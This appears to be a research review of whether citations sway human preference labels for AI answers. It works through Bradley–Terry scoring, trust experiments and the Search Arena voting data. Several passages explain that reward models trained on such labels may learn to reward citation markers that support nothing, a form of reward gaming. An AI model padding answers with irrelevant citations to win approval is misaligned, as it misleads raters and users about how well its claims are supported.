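# Do visible citations sway human preference labels, whether or not the sources support the answer?

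## What is a preference label, and how could citations distort it?

A preference label is a record of which of two AI answers to the same question a person, called the rater, chose as better. The rater may be a paid annotator, a specialist or a volunteer on a public website, but the task is much the same. Companies and research groups collect these labels by the thousand because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

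Many of the answers that raters now compare have citations, which are bracketed numbers or links that point to a web page or paper. A citation should show where a claim comes from, but sometimes the link works and the page is on the right subject, yet the page doesn't contain the claim. If raters favour such answers anyway, their labels will reflect the appearance of evidence, and so will whatever developers build on those labels. Findings on whether raters do this conflict. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that volunteer voters tended to choose answers with more citations, while Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that researchers tended to choose answers with fewer citations but more varied sources.

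### One comparison, three uses

In a typical set-up, the rater sees two answers side by side, without the names of the systems that wrote them, and clicks on one. Some interfaces also offer "tie" or "both bad". The stored record contains the question, the two answers and the winner, but not the reason for the choice. Hou and colleagues point out that the people who collect labels often leave the criteria open, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on a model to infer them later. So a rater who opened the sources and found the claims there leaves the same label as a rater who liked the look of the citation numbers.

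Developers use preference labels in three ways. First, they train a reward model to score answers to questions, then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. WebGPT, a web-browsing system that OpenAI described in 2021, was an early example with cited answers. Second, they rank systems on a leaderboard. Third, they report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters chose a system's answer over one from a baseline, such as an older model or a human writer.

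If raters favor answers with citations, the bias would affect each use of preference labels differently. When a system cites sources and its baseline doesn't, the system's win rate would include the full bias, but most of it would cancel out if both cite similarly. On a leaderboard, systems that cite heavily would move up. In a reward model, the bias would become part of what the next round of training optimizes for.

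### From labels to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If A leads by one point, P is about 0.73, and if it leads by two, P is about 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. On a leaderboard, each system has a single r, while in a reward model, a neural network computes a separate r for each question and answer.

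To train that network, developers take each label and compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the rater's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, it gives the actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which means raising the scores of answers like those that won. The loss includes no measure of whether the cited pages support the claims. Citation markers are part of the text the network reads, so if answers with markers win more often, it can learn to score answers higher for having them.

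Suppose raters choose an answer with citations over the same answer without them 60% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the citations would add about 0.41 points to the answer's score. An answer that wins 60% of the time when neither answer has citations would then win only 50% of the time if only its rival had them. The same 0.41 points would change the win rate much less between unevenly matched answers, raising a favourite's chance of winning from 95.3% to 96.8%. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless their answer pairs were about equally closely matched.

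The model also rests on assumptions that real raters break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that a single number captures the whole preference and that it doesn't matter who is judging. But a single score can't separate "well sourced" from "looks well sourced". And if volunteers like heavy citing while experts dislike it, a model fitted to both groups will learn an average that describes neither group.

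### Truth, support, presence and number

People often use "good citations" to cover four separate properties of a cited answer: whether the answer is true, whether its sources support it, whether it has visible citations, and how many it has.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test for whether a source supports a claim: would an ordinary reader agree with the claim if it began "According to this source"? Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968. The paragraph never mentions his age, but the dates imply it, so the claim passes. The test deliberately doesn't assess whether the claim is true, since that would also require judging how reliable the source is.

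The table takes that claim through several versions. Apart from the Wikipedia paragraph, the linked pages are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Answer | Where the links lead | True? | Supported? | Citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 | no link | yes | no source to check | 0 |
| Harrison was 25 | paragraph with both dates | yes | yes | 1 |
| Harrison was 25 | page about his garden | yes | no | 1 |
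| Harrison was 25 | paragraph with both dates, plus two pages about his garden | yes | yes, by one of three | 3 |
| Harrison was 27 | fan page that misprints his birth year as 1941 | no | yes | 1 |
| Harrison was 27 | page about his garden | no | no | 1 |

The garden link is an irrelevant citation, meaning a real page that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A link to a page that does not exist would be a fabricated citation, which a rater can catch with one click. The fan page shows that a source can support a false answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) also notes that an answer can be wrong because it faithfully repeats a wrong document. The paper separately considers whether the model used the source to produce its answer or found it afterwards to fit an answer it already had. A rater cannot tell which happened from the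 answer.

Real answers are more complicated than the table because many sentences contain several claims, and a page may support only some of them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) therefore let annotators grade a citation as giving full, partial or no support. They also explain why adding links doesn't make up for inaccurate citations. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would leave nothing unsupported, but nearly all of its citations would be useless.

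"Harrison was 25" looks almost the same on the rater's screen with the good link as with the garden link, and only someone who opens the page, or at least reads the address, can tell them apart. The garden version has the same words as the version with no link, and neither provides any evidence. If raters choose the garden version more often, they are giving credit for the link alone.

### The citation effect

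That comparison leads to a definition. The citation effect is the change in an answer's chance of winning when its citations change and its text does not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, supply the framework, which they borrow from the statistics of medical trials. What the rater reads is the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Take an answer A, a rival B and a rater. Let L(cited) be 1 if the rater would choose A with its citations showing, and 0 if not. Let L(uncited) be the same for A with the same words and no citations. Then

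citation effect = average of [L(cited) − L(uncited)]

over many raters and many pairs. A value of 0.05 means that the citations add five percentage points to A's chance of winning. There is really a family of these effects, since the citations may be supporting or irrelevant, one or ten. The effect of irrelevant citations is the one that would show raters paying for nothing.

For any one rater and pair, researchers see only one of the two outcomes, because a rater who has judged the answer with links can't then judge it fresh without them. Researchers can instead assign the versions at random to different raters and compare averages.

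Comparing how often cited and uncited answers won in a large set of existing votes does not isolate the effect of citations. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example about tone. If the negative answers in a dataset also tend to have more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers measures tone and typos together. The comparison can then show a large "effect" of tone on a reward model that ignores tone.

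Length is the obvious confounder when measuring the effect of citations. If raters ignore citations but pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and the answer with more citations is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, then the answer with more citations will win 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), even though citations have no effect. Search Arena's voters did favour longer answers, and Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational". Confounding can also hide a real preference for citations. If weaker systems cite more, raters may like citations and still vote against the answers that have the most.

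Preference labels also depend on who votes, and on open platforms users judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like such answers. The same could easily hold for citations. Researchers could ask questions that get answers with long reference lists and also like those lists, while casual users do neither. The pairs with a big gap in citations would then come mostly from people who care about citations, and the estimated effect of citations would describe those people rather than everyone.

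Good studies adjust for length and other features, but this works only for features that the researchers measured and that sometimes vary independently of one another. If every answer with links came from a system that searches the web, and every answer without links came from one that doesn't, no statistical method could separate the effect of the links from the effect of the searching.

Citations are easier to study experimentally than most features of text, because a link can be deleted without changing the words. To change the tone of an answer, Reber and colleagues had to ask a language model to rewrite it. The model also fixed typos, so they had it rewrite the text a second time to cancel out the side effects. However, adding links to an answer written without them may not have the same effect as removing them from an answer written around its sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated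 Responses* (2025) reports an experiment that compared answers with valid citations, random citations or none, but it measured trust rather than choices between two answers.

The correlations still matter for what a model might learn from the labels, though understanding what raters are doing requires the causal effect. Hou and colleagues, who also stress that their results are correlations, note that an automated judge (a language model that compares answers in place of a person) can learn to rely on a feature that has no causal effect on anyone's preference. The same should be true of reward models. If answers with citations win more often in the labels, one may learn to score citations even if raters were responding to length.

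### When favouring a cited answer is reasonable

One good reason to lean towards the answer with sources is that citations suggest the system looked something up, and looking things up helps a great deal. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. On the US and Canadian questions, turning web search off lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. So a rater who knows nothing about the subject and sees links under only one answer has some reason to prefer it.

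That reason does not justify preferring whichever system cites more. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, and got 93.7% of questions right, while GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% and got 85.0% right. Across the six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy (0.31, p = 0.54). Six systems are far too few to rule out a correlation, and because all of them cited sources most of the time, the result provides little evidence about whether cited answers are more accurate than uncited ones.

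The other good reason is that a reader can check a link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without three real and relevant links. When the AI gave an answer with no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and cut agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. And although people followed wrong answers less often when they had links, they rated those answers as better justified, at 3.90 out of 7 compared with 2.81 without links. A preference label is probably closer to that rating than to the decision whether to believe the answer, so links could help people avoid mistakes and still inflate the labels of wrong answers.

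Favouring a cited answer is an error when the rater credits it for support that the source doesn't provide. A rater who has half a minute per comparison and doesn't know the subject may be right, on average, to choose the answer with links. But when the linked page doesn't support the answer, the label is still wrong, and a reward model has only the label to learn from.

Quick checks don't help much either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the leading models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% led to a page that supported the claim. A rater who only confirms that a link opens a page on the right topic has not checked whether the page supports the claim, which is where citations fail most often.

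## Do added sources raise trust even when they are wrong?

Visible sources make people trust an answer slightly more, and wrong sources seem to raise trust about as much as right ones, mostly because few people look at them. The evidence comes from experiments that randomly attached sources to answers, which avoids the confounding that affects analyses of existing votes. But most of these experiments measured trust in a single answer, so applying the results to preference labels requires extra assumptions.

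The two largest experiments both began in March 2024. Both teams concluded that citations raise trust even when they are random or hallucinated, but their data don't fully support that conclusion.

### Random links under people's own questions

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the trust experiment mentioned above, which the team published as *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person asked ten questions of their own, read answers from GPT-4 that the software had cut to three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

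The software assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations, which appeared as [1] or [1,2,3,4,5]. For "valid" citations, it searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results. For "random" citations, it attached links it had found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could have come with a page about mortgages. Because of the search, cited answers arrived a little later than uncited ones.

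The "valid" links may not have supported the answer. They were search results for an answer that GPT-4 had already written, and Ding and colleagues don't report checking whether the pages supported it. So the experiment compares links that were probably on topic with links that almost certainly weren't.

Answers with no citations were rated 7.73 on average, those with one 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Ding and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while adjusting for the others, including age, education, politics and other personal details. The coefficient for having citations was +0.394, about the same as the 0.37 points by which answers to factual questions outscored answers to other questions. The coefficient for random citations was −0.268.

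Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that valid citations added 0.394 points on a ten-point scale and random ones added 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points. An effect of 0.126 points is weak support for the claim that random citations raise trust. Even if all 3,040 ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.2 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The subtraction also doesn't fit the averages. Answers with citations, valid and random together, averaged 8.14, which is 0.41 above the uncited ones. If valid citations added 0.394 and random ones 0.126, the combined difference should be only about 0.28. Adjusting for age and politics rarely moves an estimate that far in a randomised experiment. The coding may explain the mismatch. Ding and colleagues describe a three-by-two design. If people who saw no citations were also tagged "valid" or "random" in the data,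 0.394 is the average effect of both kinds of citation. The printed standard errors also fit this reading better. Random citations would then have added roughly 0.2 points, perhaps as much as 0.26.

A bigger problem is the way Ding and colleagues counted the ratings. Some people are simply more trusting than others, so ten ratings from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by participant, but the printed regression command has no clustering option. With ten ratings each, the true standard errors are larger than the printed ones by a factor of

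√(1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. The +0.394 stays statistically significant as long as ρ is below about 0.44. The −0.268 stops being significant once ρ passes 0.16, which is not a high bar for ratings of the same chatbot by the same person. Ding and colleagues posted their data online, so anyone could rerun the regression with clustering.

The same caution applies to the number of citations. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between one citation and five (0.067 points), and they suggest that one well-chosen source may be enough for most readers. But if ρ were a moderate 0.3, the interval around that difference would run from about −0.3 to +0.45, so a second rise as large as the first would still be possible. Also, "[1,2,3,4,5]" at the end of three sentences doesn't look very different from "[1]". The null result is therefore weak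 evidence against the correlation in Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to win.

### How could unseen links lower trust?

Participants saw only the numerals unless they moved the mouse over a link, which showed its web address. They did so for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who were shown citations, 83 checked at least once. People with five citations were more likely to check (59 of 101) than people with one (24 of 96).

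For the other 90% of answers, random citations looked exactly the same as valid ones, so it is unclear why answers with random citations got lower ratings.

If people checked one in ten answers, the checked answers account for only about 0.07 of the 0.268-point penalty for random citations. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below the average for valid citations. To produce the whole penalty, each would have had to lose about 2.7 points. The real share may be even smaller, because people shown random citations checked less often than people shown valid ones.

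Ding and colleagues tested whether catching one bad link made people suspicious of every later answer. They compared ratings of the three questions before a check with ratings of the three after it and found no significant change, even when the link was random.

Much of the gap is therefore most likely due to chance. The comparison is between 87 people who got random citations and 110 who got valid ones, all asking different questions, and a few harsh raters in the first group could produce a difference this large. If so, random citations raised trust more than the coefficients suggest. People who never check citations can't tell random ones from valid ones, and the two kinds together added about 0.4 points. For these people, an irrelevant citation probably adds closer to 0.4 points than 0.13.

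This argument supports the headline better than the regression does, but it applies only to people who don't check. Among checked answers, those with random citations did no better than uncited answers (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). This is the only direct comparison between random citations and no citations that Ding and colleagues report.

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Low trust may have led people to check, rather than the other way round, because they chose when to check and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to. The researchers favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

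### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with tighter control over what people read. Their 4,927 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone saw answers to the same nine queries, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral took the text from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same words with clickable references. (Four other groups tested different features, such as coloured highlighting of uncertain claims.)

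Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. References raised this score by 0.091 points (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.13) and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points (0.06 to 0.18).

These intervals are also too narrow, because the standard errors again treat each person's nine ratings as independent. Unlike Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often a random grouping produced a difference as large as the real one. This happened 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing, whereas the printed standard errors imply less than 0.1% for both. For trust, a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.042, twice the printed one, and an interval of roughly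 0.01 to 0.17. References probably did raise trust, but only by about a tenth of a point out of seven.

As a rough check on the other experiment, if Ding and colleagues' standard errors also doubled, the +0.394 estimate for having citations would only just remain significant, and the −0.268 estimate for random citations would not.

To test the effect of invalid references, Li and Aral gave each person in the reference group seven queries, a random three with an invalid reference and the other four with only valid ones. Comparing each person's ratings with one another controls for some people rating more generously than others. Invalid references changed trust by −0.021 points, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.01. The same calculation gave similar differences (−0.012, −0.012 and −0.028) in three groups where nothing varied between the answers, so the invalid references had no detectable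 effect on trust.

However, "invalid" means that Li and Aral replaced one link in the answer and left any others as they were. The result shows that one bad link doesn't put people off, but not that people trust an answer with only bad links more than an answer with no links. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) later summarised the experiment as showing that references increased trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated", which the design doesn't quite support.

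There is even less evidence on irrelevant citations, the kind that matters most for preference labels. The replacement link was broken in five of the seven answers and led to a real but irrelevant page in only two. For those two, the difference was −0.009 points, with an interval of about −0.14 to 0.12. With an interval that wide, irrelevant links could have cancelled the whole benefit of having references or doubled it.

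The experiment's best test of a wrong source was accidental. The comparison left out the other two queries because Google's own answers to them were already faulty. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google had listed measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising spending, and had cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Anyone who read the article's title could have spotted the mistake, yet inflation was one of only three queries out of nine on which references significantly raised trust. The other faulty answer, about vaccines, misreported the ages in its source, and references made no significant difference there. Two queries can't settle much, but in the inflation case people trusted a wrong answer more because it had a source.

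There was little sign that people noticed invalid references. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each query and clicked slightly more, but they didn't spend significantly longer or click significantly more when a reference was invalid. Li and Aral also found that people who met an invalid reference in their first answer, when they were paying most attention, didn't trust that answer or later ones less.

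References raised trust more among participants without a college degree than among those with one, and more among people who had not worked in technology than among those who had. Li and Aral conclude that less educated people are more vulnerable to answers that only look rigorous. Another possible explanation is that participants with degrees already trusted AI answers more, so references had less room to raise their trust. Differences between subgroups are also hard to estimate reliably when the overall effect only just passes the reshuffling test. If these differences are real, two companies could ask different annotators the same question and collect labels with different amounts of citation bias.

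### Later studies

Several smaller experiments since then have had mixed results. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 liberals and conservatives read six screenshots of chatbot answers about divisive topics such as abortion and gun laws, with either three citations or none. Citations had no significant effect on how competent or ethical people thought the chatbot was. However, people rated it 0.55 points higher out of seven on competence, and almost a full point higher on ethics, when its answers confirmed their politics than when they challenged them.

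These findings may be compatible. A study of 66 people would probably miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral measured. Li and Aral also found no significant effect of references for most divisive topics (gun control, immigration, healthcare and climate change). Citations may raise trust more when people have no firm opinion on the topic. The screenshots also came from separate chatbot replies, so the cited and uncited versions had different wording.

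Sohn, Hong and Park tried to measure behaviour instead of trust. In a pilot study presented in November 2025, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, they gave people trivia questions with a chatbot's answer and a source that either matched the answer or had nothing to do with it. When the chatbot expressed no doubt, participants accepted 63% of answers with matching sources and 60% of answers with unrelated ones. Among answers whose source people opened, the rates were 58% and 16%.

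One would expect that pattern if people who don't open sources trust bad ones. But the study had six participants, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. There is no obvious reason why people would accept more answers with unrelated sources, so the pilot is weak evidence.

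The information a citation displays could matter as much as its presence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built citations for a chatbot that analyses website traffic. When a user points at a figure, a panel shows the steps and results behind it. In two experiments with 90 people each, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate, compared with no explanation. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, pointing at a citation revealed only a web address, which gives readers much less information for spotting mistakes.

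### From trusting one answer to choosing between two

How much would these changes in trust affect a preference label? A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose a rater forms a trust score for each answer and picks the one with the higher score. If the answers are otherwise equally good on average, the cited one wins with probability

P = Φ( d / (s × √(2(1 − r))) )

where d is the rise in trust from the citation and s is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much they vary. The correlation r says how closely a rater's scores for two answers to the same question move together, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If d is zero, P is 50%.

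The table uses s = 2.3 for Ding and colleagues and s = 1.2 for Li and Aral. Nobody in these experiments rated two answers to the same question, so r is a guess. The table shows a low guess and a high one.

| Comparison | Rise in trust (d) | Win rate if r = 0 | Win rate if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, citations against none | 0.394 of 10 | 55% | 61% |
| Ding and colleagues, random against none, low estimate | 0.126 of 10 | 52% | 53% |
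| Ding and colleagues, random against none, high estimate | 0.26 of 10 | 53% | 57% |
| Li and Aral, references against none | 0.091 of 7 | 52% | 55% |

On these figures, adding citations would change the win rate by between two and eleven percentage points. The estimate depends about as much on the choice of r as on the choice of experiment.

The effect may well be larger in practice. Someone who rates a single answer may not notice that it lacks sources, but a rater who sees two answers side by side will almost certainly notice that only one has them. If the wording is identical, r is close to 1 and the answers differ only in their citations. Nearly every rater might then pick the cited version, even if citations raise each rater's trust by only a tenth of a point.

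Other reasons suggest a smaller effect on preference labels. Citations matter less when one answer is clearly better, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Raters also usually choose the better answer, not the more trustworthy one, so they may weigh clarity or tone more heavily than sources. Often both answers have citations, so much of the effect cancels out. In thousands of Google searches in 2025, Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of Google's AI answers on topics other than Covid.

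Citations can also affect more than trust. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links made wrong answers seem better justified but lowered agreement with them, so the two measures lead to opposite predictions about votes.

Experiments on actual choices avoid this guesswork. In an early one, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues altered one of two answers and checked whether people and language models changed their choice. The alterations included adding fake references, planting factual errors and decorating the text. Across all the alterations, both people and models were vulnerable, to varying degrees. The language models tested are several generations old, so the results for automated judges are mainly of historical interest. Fake references are also easier to catch than irrelevant ones, and adding them makes an answer longer.

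*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) comes closer to ordinary labelling. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one based on relevant passages and the other deliberately weaker, and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with extra information about each answer and chose again. They picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons the first time and 165 of 300 the second.

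In 100 of the 300 comparisons, the extra information was a list of passages supporting the better answer. In another 100, links tied each statement in that answer to a passage. Workers switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 23 cases with the list and 27 with the links. These shifts are much larger than the trust ratings would predict, but the set-up exaggerates them. When the better answer gained its sources, the weaker one gained a notice saying that nobody could trace its claims to any source, which a real comparison screen doesn't have. Everyone also saw the version with sources second, so some workers may have changed their minds because they were asked again. In addition, six of the 21 workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

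This study can't show whether workers would have followed misleading sources just as readily, because its sources were always truthful and always belonged to the better answer. The workers' written comments suggest they might on factual questions, where some said that quoted sources made an answer look authoritative or that they couldn't verify numbers without them. On matters of opinion, several dismissed sources as unnecessary. Many also preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

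Trust ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the citation effect, but not to its size. If two answers are of similar quality and only one has citations, a cautious guess is that raters will prefer the cited answer a few percentage points more often than they would without the citations. The effect could be far larger when the answers are nearly identical, and close to zero when one is clearly better or both cite sources.

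## Do users voting on AI search answers reward citations that support nothing?

On Search Arena, a public website where people compare AI search systems, voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. These were real choices between two answers, which most of the trust experiments lacked. But nobody assigned the citations at random, and an answer with more irrelevant citations probably also makes more claims, so the citations may explain only part of the preference.

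### Where the votes came from

Miroyan and colleagues opened Search Arena on 18 March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, needed no account and could ask whatever they liked. Users wanted a simple fact in only 19% of their questions. In the rest, they wanted things like recommendations, analysis, instructions or a piece of writing.

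A visitor typed a question and got answers from two anonymous systems, side by side. Nearly all the systems searched the web, and all came from Perplexity, Google or OpenAI. The answers had clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. At any point the visitor could vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad".

Each company formats citations in its own way, which could reveal which company's system produced an answer. The software therefore randomly showed some answers in the company's format and others in a standard one. In Miroyan and colleagues' first analysis, of about 7,000 votes, the standard format had a small but significant advantage of about one percentage point. In the full dataset, the format made no significant difference to votes or rankings.

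Miroyan and colleagues randomised the format of the citations but nothing else about them. The result suggests that voters don't much care how the brackets look. The answers kept their links in either format, so the team had to rely on correlations to study how the links themselves affect votes.

### How citations enter the Bradley–Terry model

The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), in which the group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate the substance of answers from their length and formatting. It extends the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for each such feature. For citations it works like this:

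1. For each vote, count the citations in answer A and in answer B.
2. Compute the relative gap, (A − B) / (A + B). Ten citations against five gives 0.33, and so does two against one, while ten against nine gives only 0.05.
3. Normalise the gaps across all votes, which gives each vote a value z.
4. Add z to the formula with its own coefficient, γ:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

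5. Find the scores and the γ that together best predict the votes.

A positive γ means that the answer with more citations wins more often than the systems' scores alone would predict, and a γ of zero means that citations don't improve the prediction.

Since each system has its own score, γ depends on how results shift when the gap in citations between two systems is larger or smaller than usual for that pair. That removes one big source of confounding, which is that some systems both cite a lot and write good answers. It doesn't remove confounding from differences between one answer and the next. When a search turns up plenty of useful pages, the same system will probably write a better answer and also cite more.

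The size of the effect depends on the third step, but LMSYS don't define "normalise". In statistics it usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit of z is a gap of typical size. That reading fits LMSYS's note that the coefficients must be properly normalised before anyone can compare them. If the relative gaps had a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, one unit would be the gap between seven citations and three. Miroyan and colleagues don't report the actual standard deviation.

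With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a coefficient of 0.209, an answer with twice as many citations as an equally good rival would win about 54% of the time. If "normalised" meant only the relative gap, one unit would be the largest possible gap, such as five citations against none, and the same answer would win less than 52% of the time.

For each feature, the table shows how often an answer would beat an otherwise equal one if it had a one-unit advantage in that feature. The last column converts the coefficient to the Elo scale that leaderboards use, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

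| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 58 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 36 |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.29 | 57% | 50 |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% | 47 |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | not significant | – | – |

So a typical lead in citations goes with about five extra wins per hundred votes between otherwise equal answers. That is less than for length, but enough to matter on a leaderboard. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for researchers, the coefficient for citation count was only 0.039.

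The association was strongest for questions asking for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. Perhaps people need sources less when they can test the advice themselves, or perhaps analysis benefits more from wide reading, which also brings more citations.

### Sorting citations by what they support

A preference for more citations would be harmless if the extra ones were good. Miroyan and colleagues tested this by sampling about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question and checking the cited pages. They scraped the pages, or used official interfaces or video transcripts for sites such as Reddit and YouTube. After dropping the samples they couldn't retrieve, they had 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages.

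Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. It read the page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Miroyan and colleagues counted the pairs with each label in each of the two answers and used these three counts in the Bradley–Terry model in place of the single citation count.

Supporting and irrelevant pairs were both associated with more wins, at 0.29 and 0.27. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two. Their conference poster describes users more broadly as "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". In *Search Arena & What We’re Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu told the public that references make an answer feel credible even if users don't click on them. That may well be true, but the team reports no data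 on clicks.

Both coefficients are uncertain, so the true difference between them could be larger than it looks. With one vote from each of 780 conversations, the margin of error on a single coefficient would be at least ±0.14. The coefficient for irrelevant pairs would still be clearly positive, somewhere between 0.13 and 0.41. But the margin on the difference between the two coefficients would be about ±0.2, and wider if answers with many supporting pairs also tend to have many irrelevant ones. Voters could value supporting citations about twice as much as irrelevant ones, and a sample this size might easily miss the difference.

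Equal coefficients also don't mean that one irrelevant citation has the same effect as one supporting citation. Suppose answer A has six supporting pairs and two irrelevant ones, while answer B has three supporting and one irrelevant. The relative gap is 0.33 for both labels, although A leads by three supporting pairs and only one irrelevant pair. Estimating the effect of a single citation of each kind would require a regression on the raw counts.

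Citations that contradict the answer showed no significant effect in either direction, which is the most puzzling result. If voters rewarded links just for being there, these links should help too, since they look the same on the screen. Voters may have noticed some of the contradictions, or noticed that the claims were wrong, cancelling out the benefit of the links. That would count against the idea that voters respond only to the presence of citations.

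Contradictions may also have been too rare for the regression to detect an effect. Miroyan and colleagues don't say how many there were. If exactly one of the two answers contained a contradiction in 5% of the 780 conversations, there would be only 39 such pairs, and the margin of error on the contradicted answers' win rate would be about 16 percentage points. Voters could then choose the contradicted answer only 40% of the time without the regression detecting it. So this null result is compatible with voters either ignoring contradictions or penalizing them quite heavily.

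### What else could produce the pattern?

The obvious alternative explanation is that voters prefer answers that cover more, and such answers have more claim-link pairs of every kind. An extra irrelevant pair often adds a claim as well as a link, and that claim may be true and useful even if the cited page doesn't contain it. A voter who never looked at a citation could therefore prefer the answer with more irrelevant pairs for its extra claims.

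Length explains some of this. Miroyan and colleagues describe adding the three counts to the model but don't mention also including length. Suppose that length has its usual coefficient of 0.334, that each count correlates with length at 0.5, and that supporting and irrelevant counts correlate with each other at 0.3. A regression without length would then give both counts a coefficient of about 0.13, nearly half of what the team found, even if voters ignored citations.

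Length probably can't explain all of it, though. Citation count stayed significant in Miroyan and colleagues' first analysis, which also controlled for length and types of source. But one answer can contain more facts than another of the same length, which usually gives it more places to put a citation. Nobody has adjusted these votes for the number of claims or for how fully an answer deals with the question.

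The labels are another weak point. The instructions to Gemini defined "irrelevant" as completely irrelevant, but the cases that Miroyan and colleagues inspected were often closer than that. Some cited a loosely related page, and others drew an inference that went slightly beyond the source. None of the three labels covers partial support. Many of the citations labeled irrelevant therefore came close to supporting their claims, and even a voter who opened the page might have been satisfied.

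A claim can also have two citations, one that supports it and one that doesn't. That claim adds one pair to each count, even though it is supported. If the scraper retrieved only a cookie notice or the first paragraph of an article, Gemini might label the page irrelevant when a human reader would find the claim on the live page.

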